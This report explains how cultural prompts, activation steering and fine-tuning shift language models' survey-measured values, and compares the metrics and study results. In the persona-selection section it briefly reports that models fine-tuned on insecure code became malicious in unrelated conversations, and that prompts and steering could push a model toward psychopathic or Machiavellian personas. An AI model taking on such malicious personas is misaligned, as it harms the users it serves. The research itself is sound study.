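# Cultural prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to change a language model's values

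## What is a model's value default, and how is a change in it measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). When people ask such models about religion, family, sex or political authority, the answers resemble the opinions of some populations, mostly Western ones, more than those of others. A developer who wants different answers can name a country or culture in the prompt, alter the model's internal activations while it runs, or train it further on local data. Anyone can write a prompt, whereas training takes data, computing power and staff. Many countries are nevertheless building "regional" or "sovereign" models (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025, *Fluent but Foreign*). If one sentence in a prompt moves the answers about as far as training does, it is unclear what the training has added.

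To compare the methods at all, one has to know which answers each of them changes and how researchers measure the change.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model massive amounts of diverse data to produce a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A base model only continues text, and it treats even an instruction as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Given the line "How important is God in your life?", it may answer, but it may just as well produce the next item of a questionnaire or the opening of a magazine article.

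Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it produces the familiar assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, they collect comparisons between answers and make the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a separate reward model, which learns from the comparisons how to score outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the model's weights without a reward model.

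In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described this change with its *persona selection model*. On this account, the "Assistant" is a character in a dialogue that the language model is continuing. A base model can already play the character in a rudimentary way, and post-training adjusts how the character responds. This is a hypothesis about what training does, but it explains why researchers talk about personas where one might expect them to talk about beliefs.

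Base models have measurable opinions too. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models, four of them base models, American poll questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter (A, B, C and so on) as the next token, excluded refusals, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The result is a distribution of opinions that can be compared with poll results.

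### Three ways to change the answers

Prompting changes only the model's input. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested a version called cultural prompting, in which the model receives an instruction to respond as "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", followed by a survey question. The effect lasts as long as the instruction remains in the text the model is processing.

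Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three kinds of country prompt. In the first, the user mentions being from a country. The second asks the model to answer as if it were from there, and the third asks it to predict what someone from there would say. The same four models gave noticeably different answers under the three wordings, so the prompts are not interchangeable.

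Activation steering works inside the model. At each layer of the network a long list of numbers, the activation, represents each token, and each layer updates the list before handing it on. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, steered a model towards a culture as follows. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in the cultural cue, for instance the same question with and without "I live in" and a country's name. They recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt and averaged them within each group. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

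v = (mean activation with the cue) − (mean activation without it)

While the model generated an answer, the researchers added a multiple of this vector v to the activation h at the chosen layer, so that h became h + αv, where α sets the strength. They chose the layer by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking where this changed the answer. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the addition stops.

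Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change persists across conversations. Many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To a large weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% of that number. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, used LoRA to train models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on simulated conversations in which a larger model played people from a given culture at a teahouse or in an office.

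### The default and the prompted answer

A model's value default is the set of values it expresses when the prompt doesn't mention a country, culture or persona. An answer given when the prompt does mention one is called the prompted answer. A single survey question is enough to show how much the two can differ.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model built at Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When the question named no country, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, but only about 31% of actual Russian respondents chose that option. The model gave "morally acceptable" a probability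 of 0.5%, although 42.1% of the Russian respondents chose it.

The prompt overshot badly, and it did not change the default. A user in Moscow who asks the same question the next day without mentioning Russia gets the default 0.8% again.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on Russian survey data, and every training example begins by asking how someone from Russia would respond. Training might bring the 73.9% down to 31%, and a study that tested the model only with Russia in the prompt would correctly report a large improvement. When the prompt names no country, the answer could still be 0.8%, because nothing in the data tied such prompts to Russian opinion. It could also have changed, because the model uses the same weights to answer both kinds of question, so finding out would require testing the model without naming the country.

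Published studies differ in whether they measure a model's default answers as well as its prompted ones. Liu and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the demographic profile of a survey respondent before each question, so their gains are in prompted answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on survey answers and kept a persona of about sixty words in the prompt throughout, so those results also concern prompted answers. Agarwal and colleagues measured both by asking models built for India each question on its own and with an instruction to be an average person from a given country.

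Tao and colleagues measured what they call the default with the instruction "You are an average human being", or one of nine variants such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". This wording names no country, but it does give the model a minimal persona, and a bare question might get a somewhat different answer. The result can reasonably be counted as a default if the wording is kept in mind. A question in Turkish also names no country, though it hints at a Turkish user. The answer is still a default, but it is the model's default in Turkish, which may differ from its default in English.

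The explicit-implicit localization gap, a term from Veselovsky and colleagues, is the difference between what a model can produce when told the context and what it produces when left to infer it. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They measured the gap on questions about names, cities and customs by comparing English questions that stated the country with local-language questions that did not. It exceeded 10 percentage points for most models and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. These tasks mostly test knowledge of a country, which is different from expressing its people's values. In both cases, though, a model may be able to give a local answer and still not give it by default.

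### The surveys

Researchers need human answers to the same questions to say that a model's answers are closer to those of one country than another. Most use the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. Its interviewers ask representative national samples a standard set of questions on religion, work, family, gender equality, democracy, migration and many other topics. Most of the human data in recent studies of language models comes from the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, although the final update added interviews conducted in India in 2023. That update was released in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

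The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map reduces ten of the survey's questions to two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the description of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. It uses the questions about abortion, the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. It uses the questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, tolerance of homosexuality, and whether people prefer political voice and free speech to order and stable prices.

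Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from individual responses using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few directions along which answers vary most. The map's two axes account for 39% of the variation in answers to the ten questions. People in countries that are close together on the map can therefore still answer particular questions differently, and a model can be close to a country without answering as its people do.

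Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Separately for each question, it gives the share of respondents in each surveyed country who chose each option.

A different tradition began with the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries from roughly 0 to 100 on six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His page *The 6D model of national culture* cautions that the scores are rough "climate maps" and that values vary a good deal within each country. The scores describe nations, so India's are a poor guide to any particular Indian's values.

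### The measures

Researchers often report a single alignment score, but the formula and the meaning of a good score vary from study to study.

The score on the cultural map is the straight-line distance between the model's position and a country's average. Researchers find the model's position by converting its ten answers into two coordinates with the same procedure they use for people. In Tao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 from Finland's average and 4.10 from Jordan's.

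When each simulated respondent corresponds to a real one, researchers can measure the share of answers that match. This measure is simple, but it is easy to overrate because guesses that ignore differences between individuals can also score well. In the test set Ziaei used, which covers six questions in twelve countries, always guessing the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of respondents' answers. Guessing the most common answer in each country would match 63.2%, even though every simulated citizen of a country would then give the same answers.

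Other measures compare whole distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions P and Q over the answer options k is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

and Liu and colleagues average it over questions. It is zero when the distributions agree. It also depends on which distribution comes first, and it becomes infinite if Q gives no probability to an option that occurs in P. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems: one compares each distribution with the average of the two, takes the mean of the two divergences, and then the square root. Durmus and colleagues report one minus this distance, so that a higher number means more similar. Agarwal and colleagues go a step further and subtract a model's similarity to the United States from its similarity to India, which gives a positive number for an Indian tilt and a negative one for an American tilt. They also divide the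 result by one minus the similarity between the two countries themselves, because there is little room to lean either way where Indians and Americans already agree.

None of these formulas takes account of the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the case where every human answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" is then exactly as wrong, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as one that always says "not at all". They chose the Wasserstein distance W for this reason. Picture the model's distribution as piles of earth on a numbered line; W is the least work, in amount times distance, that turns them into the human piles. On a question with N options the largest possible value is N − 1, so their alignment score is the average over questions of

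1 − W / (N − 1)

which runs from 0 to 1. Ziaei reports W in plain scale points without this division, and the two sets of figures cannot go into one column.

The last measure is the spread of the answers. Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the model varies as much as people do, and 0 means that it always gives the same answer. The source of the spread differs between studies. Ziaei takes one answer from each of many personas, so the spread comes from differences between personas. In the method of Santurkar and colleagues, it comes from the model's answer probabilities for a single prompt. A default is measured without personas, so its spread can come only from these probabilities or from repeated sampling.

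A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and 50% of people choose option 1 while 50% choose option 4. One model splits its answers equally between options 2 and 3. Another always picks option 1.

| Measure | Model split between 2 and 3 | Model always on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer (humans: 2.5) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1.5 |
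| 1 − W / (N − 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Share of matching answers | 0% | 50% |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance (logarithms to base 2) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, humans to model | infinite | infinite |
| Model standard deviation / human standard deviation | 0.33 | 0 |

The moderate model has the same mean as the population, so this question would add nothing to the distance between them on the cultural map, which uses averages. To match the population's distribution, half of the model's answers have to move one step down and half one step up, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The human standard deviation is 1.5 and the model's is 0.5, so the model keeps a third of the spread. No one in the population gave any of the answers it gives. The model that always picks option 1 agrees with half the population. It scores better than the moderate model on matching answers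 and Jensen-Shannon similarity, but worse on Wasserstein distance. Whether one method beats another can therefore depend on which measure is used.

To measure a change, Wedgwood and colleagues distinguish how far a model's answers shift from how much closer they get to human answers. Let B be the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer under the prompt being tested, H the human distribution, and d a distance scaled from 0 to 1. The size of the shift is d(R, B). The baseline gap is d(B, H) and the response gap is d(R, H). Directional alignment, their term for movement towards the human target, is the baseline gap minus the response gap. A model's answers can shift a lot without getting closer to the human ones. When the prompt stated that the user came from a given country, the answers of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, shifted by 0.169 on average, while the gap to the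 human answers rose slightly from 0.317 to 0.324.

The same arithmetic works for fine-tuning if B is the answer before training and R is the answer after it. The prompt must be the same both times, without the country's name to measure a change in the default and with it to measure a change in the prompted answer. If the model gets the bare question before training and a prompt with the country's name after it, the comparison mixes the effects of training and prompting, and no choice of distance can separate them.

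## Why might a prompt and fine-tuning reach the same result?

Pretraining text comes from people in many countries, and much of it concerns what they think of God, marriage or the police. A model may therefore have learned how Thais tend to talk about religion before anyone prompts or fine-tunes it. If so, a prompt and fine-tuning only have to bring out that knowledge, and they could easily produce the same answers. A prompt that only names Thailand can't supply knowledge the model lacks, but fine-tuning data could.

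Most research on this question concerns mathematics, chatbots or personality rather than national values, but it has produced several general ideas about what post-training does. These ideas lead to different expectations for cultural training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took most of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and used no preference optimisation. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

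Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

Values are different from format, and only one part of the experiment dealt with anything close to values. The training set included 13 toxic or malevolent requests, for which the researchers wrote full or partial refusals. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Thirteen examples can't cover everything that people consider harmful, so the model presumably learned most of it in pretraining. A hundred survey answers from Thailand might similarly indicate whose views to express without listing all of those views.

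Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more post-training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from three families on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b), so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. Reasoning mistakes kept falling even after style and formatting mistakes stopped falling at about 100 examples.

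They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time. Much of the original support for the hypothesis came from preference judgements, which can evidently depend more on an answer's style than on its content.

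It is unclear how far this applies to values. Choosing one of four options on divorce takes no step-by-step reasoning, so a few examples might be enough. But predicting the share of Kyrgyz respondents who choose each option requires knowledge, which fine-tuning can add. Raghavendra and colleagues taught models about news events from after their pretraining, and found that models already trained to reason in steps used the new facts better than base models did. If a model's cultural scores level off after a hundred local examples, the knowledge was probably already in the model. If the scores keep rising, fine-tuning may be adding knowledge, although more data could also bring out existing knowledge more reliably.

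### How much information an adaptation needs

The dispute owes a good deal to vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length. For a task T, a performance level δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

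The program contains whatever someone adds to the model: a prompt, training data with the code to train on it, or a set of LoRA weights. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore be compared by the length of the program in bits. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B, an open base model, to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. None of the unadapted base models exceeded 30%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. Prompts tended to give the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a compressed subset of the data at medium lengths, and LoRA weights at the longest.

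Post-training made the programs much shorter. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining accessible. They note that the post-training data included the training set for this test, which could explain part of the effect.

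They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a higher score may need a longer program, so rising performance doesn't contradict the hypothesis. This defends the hypothesis but makes it less precise. They concede that no principled threshold separates a short program from a long one, and because nobody can compute the shortest program, their figures are only upper bounds on its length.

If a short adaptation makes a model match a country's survey results, that is weak evidence that the model already had the ability, because the results are short enough that the adaptation could contain them all. Suppose a survey has 200 questions with four options each, and every percentage is rounded to a whole number. Each question then has 176,851 possible results, which take 17.4 bits to write down, so one country's results for the entire survey fit into about 440 bytes. In mathematics, a short adaptation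 is good evidence that the model already had the ability, because a program that solved word problems without a language model would presumably be very long.

Naming one of 200 countries in a prompt gives a model less than 8 bits of information, which is too little to encode the answers to many survey questions. If the name alone brings the model's answers close to the survey results across many questions, most of the information about those results must already have been in the model.

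### A superposition of perspectives

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argued that a language model is a superposition of perspectives, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an individual with values of its own. They borrowed "superposition" from quantum physics, where a particle is in several states at once until someone measures it. In their view, every prompt brings out one of the model's perspectives, even if only through the prompt's language or layout. "Perspective" is a broader term than "character" here, since even a log file written by a machine has one.

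To test the idea, they gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT questionnaires on personal values and on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and varied the unrelated context around the questions. In one experiment the questions followed a Wikipedia paragraph about a kind of music, and in another they followed a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes. A third experiment formatted the questions as computer code or a configuration file. No prompt named a culture, so all the answers count as defaults. Conversation topic and format changed the scores on every value, and the music paragraphs changed the scores on all but three. For instance, the model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar.

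A model's default is therefore a range of answers. Some of the change a cultural prompt causes might come from adding any sentence at all, and comparing its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence would show how much.

The experiment's score distributions came from 50 random orderings of the answer options, so even a small difference can be statistically significant if it exceeds the effect of the ordering. Kovač and colleagues did, however, judge the shifts to be larger than those that years of development produce in people. A more serious objection is that the picture can't be used to predict whether a paragraph about reggae will make a model more or less traditional. A model with unstable answers and no perspectives could also change its answers when the layout changes. The picture would have better support if the shifted answers matched the opinions of some recognisable group across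 many questions.

### The persona selection model

*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, covers both training and prompts. The formal version, in the forum copy, starts from a distribution over personas that the model learns in pretraining. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant. Personas that would have given the answer in the example gain probability, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can narrow it further.

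A prompt and fine-tuning might reach the same result if both bring out a character the model could already play. On the selection account, fine-tuning makes such a character the model's default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a weaker claim in *The Persona Selection Model*. They write that post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant, and refining a character can change its opinions. They also allow for new abilities, such as using Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which no persona in the pretraining text knew.

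Marks and colleagues find a stricter view, that fine-tuning only conditions the base model on evidence, somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers if a coin lands heads and one it strongly dislikes if the coin lands tails. When the model continued the user's message, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while the base model typically gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which would not happen if fine-tuning had only changed the character that writes the Assistant's replies.

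Other work supports the general idea. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from the activations of base models still steered the post-trained versions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, that model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. A base model's answers can therefore be a poor guide to the characters that training can bring out.

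A commenter on the forum copy objected that the account explains results only after they are known. Models trained to write insecure code became malicious in other conversations, and the account attributes this to the kind of person who writes such code. The commenter argued that if the models had stayed harmless, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate. The objection still has some merit, and stating predictions before the training run would address it.

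*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts Marks and colleagues' account as roughly true of present models, but its author expects large-scale reinforcement learning to take models beyond any character in the pretraining text, which contains no superintelligent AI. This matters less for national values, because the text includes many Thai people. The essay also suggests that post-training weakens the other characters until the model can no longer produce them, which is more relevant here. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted behaviour just as well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they did not measure this.

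### Selection and acquisition in one formula

These ideas are easier to compare if one writes the model's answer as a mixture over characters:

p(y|x) = Σₖ p(k|x) p(y|x,k)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and k runs over the characters the model can play. The weight p(k|x) is the probability of character k given the prompt, and p(y|x,k) is the probability that this character gives answer y.

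Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) use a continuous version of this formula in *R²A* and call its two factors persona selection and persona realization. They assume that a fixed persona description in the prompt changes only selection, while training can change both. The assumption is reasonable for a prompt such as "You live in Thailand", but it fails for one that includes a table of Thai survey results, because any persona could copy answers from the table. On tasks such as asking for missing information, their trained models with no description in the prompt did better overall than the original model with one, but the scores don't show which factor had changed.

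A small example makes the difficulty clear. Suppose a model has two characters. Character A says yes to a question 20% of the time and character B 80%. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the model says yes

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

of the time. Now a developer fine-tunes it, and the figure rises to 68%. Training may have raised B's weight to 0.8 and left both characters alone, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%. That is selection. It may instead have left the weights alone and changed A's answer from 20% to about 67%, since 0.9 × 66.7% + 0.1 × 80% = 68%. That is acquisition: the model has learned something that A would not have said before. No measurement of the default can separate the two.

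Asking the model to answer as A distinguishes selection from acquisition, because A still says yes 20% of the time after selection but 67% of the time after acquisition. Asking it to answer as B doesn't distinguish them, because B says yes 80% of the time in both cases.

The test requires a prompt that strongly favours A. If the prompt multiplies the odds of A over B by only four, the selected model moves from 4 to 1 odds in favour of B to even odds, and answers yes 50% of the time. The model that acquired a new answer still answers yes about 67% of the time. The weaker prompt shrinks the difference between the models from 47 points to 17, and a researcher might mistake B's remaining influence for a change in A.

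### The Bayesian account of prompts and steering

The weights in the example can change by Bayes' rule. A "yes" is four times as likely to come from B as from A, so each "yes" multiplies the odds of B against A by four. One example raises B's weight from 0.10 to 0.31, two raise it to 0.64 and three to 0.88. On the strict conditioning view, the calculation is the same whether the examples are in the prompt or in the training data. This is the simplest reason to expect prompting and fine-tuning to reach the same result, although the numbers won't match exactly because real training repeats examples and takes steps of adjustable size.

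Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested such an account on prompts and steering, though not on fine-tuning. What they call a model's belief in a persona corresponds to the persona's weight. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the persona, while steering changes how probable it was before any evidence arrived. Both add to the logarithm of its odds:

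log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the prompt, m is the strength of steering and b is the starting value. The researchers fitted b and the constants a, γ and α to the model's behaviour. With α between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before. If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples without steering, and after 4 if steering adds 2 to the log odds.

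Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements. They tried to bring out five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions, each answered as the persona typically would. As examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

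Within this range, examples and steering can apparently substitute for each other. The result is less informative about cultures. The researchers chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so reweighting was likely to be enough. They also treated the share of persona-matching answers as the persona's weight, which assumes that a persona's own answers don't change. Each test involved only the persona and its absence, whereas a model asked about Thailand has many neighbouring cultures to choose from. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

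### What the two accounts predict

The selection and acquisition accounts lead to different expectations, which researchers can check on the same model before and after fine-tuning.

| | Selection: the weights change | Acquisition: the characters' answers change |
|---|---|---|
| The most a prompt can achieve | A good prompt on the original model matches fine-tuning | Fine-tuning gets closer than any prompt that only names the culture |
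| Untrained topics | Answers move towards the selected character's other views | Answers move little, unless the new learning generalises |
| Surviving range of personas | Other personas answer as before when the prompt names them | Other personas may give new answers even when the prompt names them |
| Reversibility | A strong enough contrary prompt restores the old answers | The old answers may return only with further training |

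In the example, any mixture of A and B says yes between 20% and 80% of the time. If fine-tuning produced 95%, it must have changed at least one character. A real model has many more characters, including some who always say yes, so a mixture could reach almost any figure on a single question. The limit is therefore useful only across many questions together. Researchers also can't try every prompt, so a gap between fine-tuning and the best prompt they found suggests but doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the characters.

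Suppose the developer trains on only the first question, and there is a second question on another topic to which A also says yes 20% of the time and B 80%. If training selects B, the share of yes answers to the second question also rises from 26% to 68%. If training only teaches A a new answer to the first question, that share stays at 26%. In practice, a model that learns something new about divorce may well apply it to abortion, so a change on a distant topic, such as trust in strangers, is better evidence of selection.

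The range of personas that remains after training may not fully fit either account. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), training changed the effects of some persona attributes more than others, though the effects generally kept their direction. It could also make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. Training that only changed the default weights should have left the named personas unchanged.

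A prompt can reverse the selection in the example, which multiplied the odds of B against A by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1. If the prompt favours A by a factor of 36, the model returns to 26%. After acquisition, A says yes 67% of the time and B 80%, so no change in the balance between them can bring the model below 67%. Selection can also be hard to reverse if training makes B a million times more likely and leaves A intact. An ordinary instruction would then fail to restore the old answers, and the model would seem to have lost them, although a long series of examples or a steering vector might still recover them.

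## How far do cultural and anthropological prompts move a model's answers?

Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's average answers closer to that country's survey results. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, it has reduced the average distance between the two by 12% to 56%, depending on the model. For some countries it makes the match worse, occasionally much worse. Prompts that describe a respondent's age and education, or ask the model to reason like an anthropologist, have had mixed results. Prompts built from people's survey answers look more promising, but they give the model information that a country's name doesn't.

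### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). Earlier researchers had tried it on GPT-3 for five countries and found that the model still misrepresented local values. Tao and colleagues covered 107 countries and territories, using the ten questions on which the cultural map is based. Their prompts described the respondent as an average human being, with or without naming a country, and told the model to reply with only a number or option.

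They repeated this with ten wordings of the description and averaged the model's positions on the map. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others. They set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model chooses among likely tokens, so each model nearly always gave its most probable answer.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their country prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The first five rows of the table below come from Tao and colleagues, and the last five come from Eren and colleagues. Each figure is the average distance between the model's position and the countries' own.

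| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

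The average distance fell in all ten models, but much of it remained. GPT-4o's average distance was still 1.57, roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

In the journal version of September 2024, Tao and colleagues instead emphasise the share of countries for which naming the country brought the model's answers closer to that country's. This was 71 to 81% with GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The share is a poor guide to the size of the effect. With GPT-3, answers moved closer for 80% of countries, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, but GPT-3's average distance from the countries' answers fell by only 12%.

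### Countries for which the name makes the match worse

With GPT-4o, naming Jordan in the prompt cut the distance between the model's answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36. The model's default answers were already close to Finland's, and naming Finland raised that distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming Luxembourg, Andorra or Switzerland also raised the distance to that country by a little over 2, and naming Taiwan raised the distance to Taiwan by 1.54, from 2.40.

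A prompt can do little to reduce the distance to a country that is already close to the default, but that doesn't explain such large increases. GPT-4o's position started 0.20 from Finland and ended up 2.43 away, so it must have moved by at least 2.23, which is nearly as much as its average default distance from all 107 countries.

Some of the overshoot may come from the method. Suppose 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted. The country's average on this yes-or-no question is 0.6, but a model that always gives the most common answer scores 1. Over ten questions, this could push the model towards the edge of the map in whichever direction the country leans. Averaging over ten wordings reduces the effect only if the wordings produce different answers. A model could give the most common Finnish answer to every question and still be placed far from Finland on the map. The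 overshoot would be smaller for Jordan if Jordanians largely agree on questions such as the importance of God.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Using the probabilities a model assigned to all the answer options, it found that country prompts moved Gemma-4-31B in the right direction but consistently not far enough. But the model was different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

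Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different survey, Hofstede's 24-question one, to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They set the temperature to its maximum and simulated 50 respondents for each of six countries, plus 50 with no country named. They calculated Hofstede's six dimensions from the average answers, then summed the absolute differences from each country's human scores.

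Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall. The exception was Llama 3.1, which moved away from five of the six, and its total distance rose by 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792, or by 24%. Luther and Brown give 30.87%, which is the reduction divided by 792 instead of 1,037, so their percentages for other models may also be somewhat high.

| Country named | Change in distance, all eight models together |
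|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

When asked to answer as French people, all eight models produced scores closer to the American ones than to the French ones. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the United States is the dominant Western culture in these models. A few questions may also explain the result. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answer hardly varied between the simulated populations, and most of the difference on each dimension came from one or two questions. Hofstede's formulas multiply the average answers by 25, 35 or 40, so an error of one point in one French average can shift a dimension's score by up to 40 points.

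The choice of survey also affects which countries a model's default answers resemble. On the cultural map, GPT-4's nearest neighbours were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. In Luther and Brown's test, GPT-4 without a country prompt was closest to Iran among the six countries and resembled all of them except the United States. The two studies used different temperatures as well as different questions. Still, a prompt can look useful on one survey and harmful on another partly because the model's default answers resemble different countries on each.

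### Letting a program search for the wording

People wrote all of these prompts by hand. Eren and colleagues also searched for better ones automatically, using DSPy, a framework for optimising prompt text. A "proposer" model writes several versions of the instruction that comes before the survey question. The model under test answers the ten questions for a set of training countries under each version. The program then calculates the average distance on the map for each version and favours those with the smallest.

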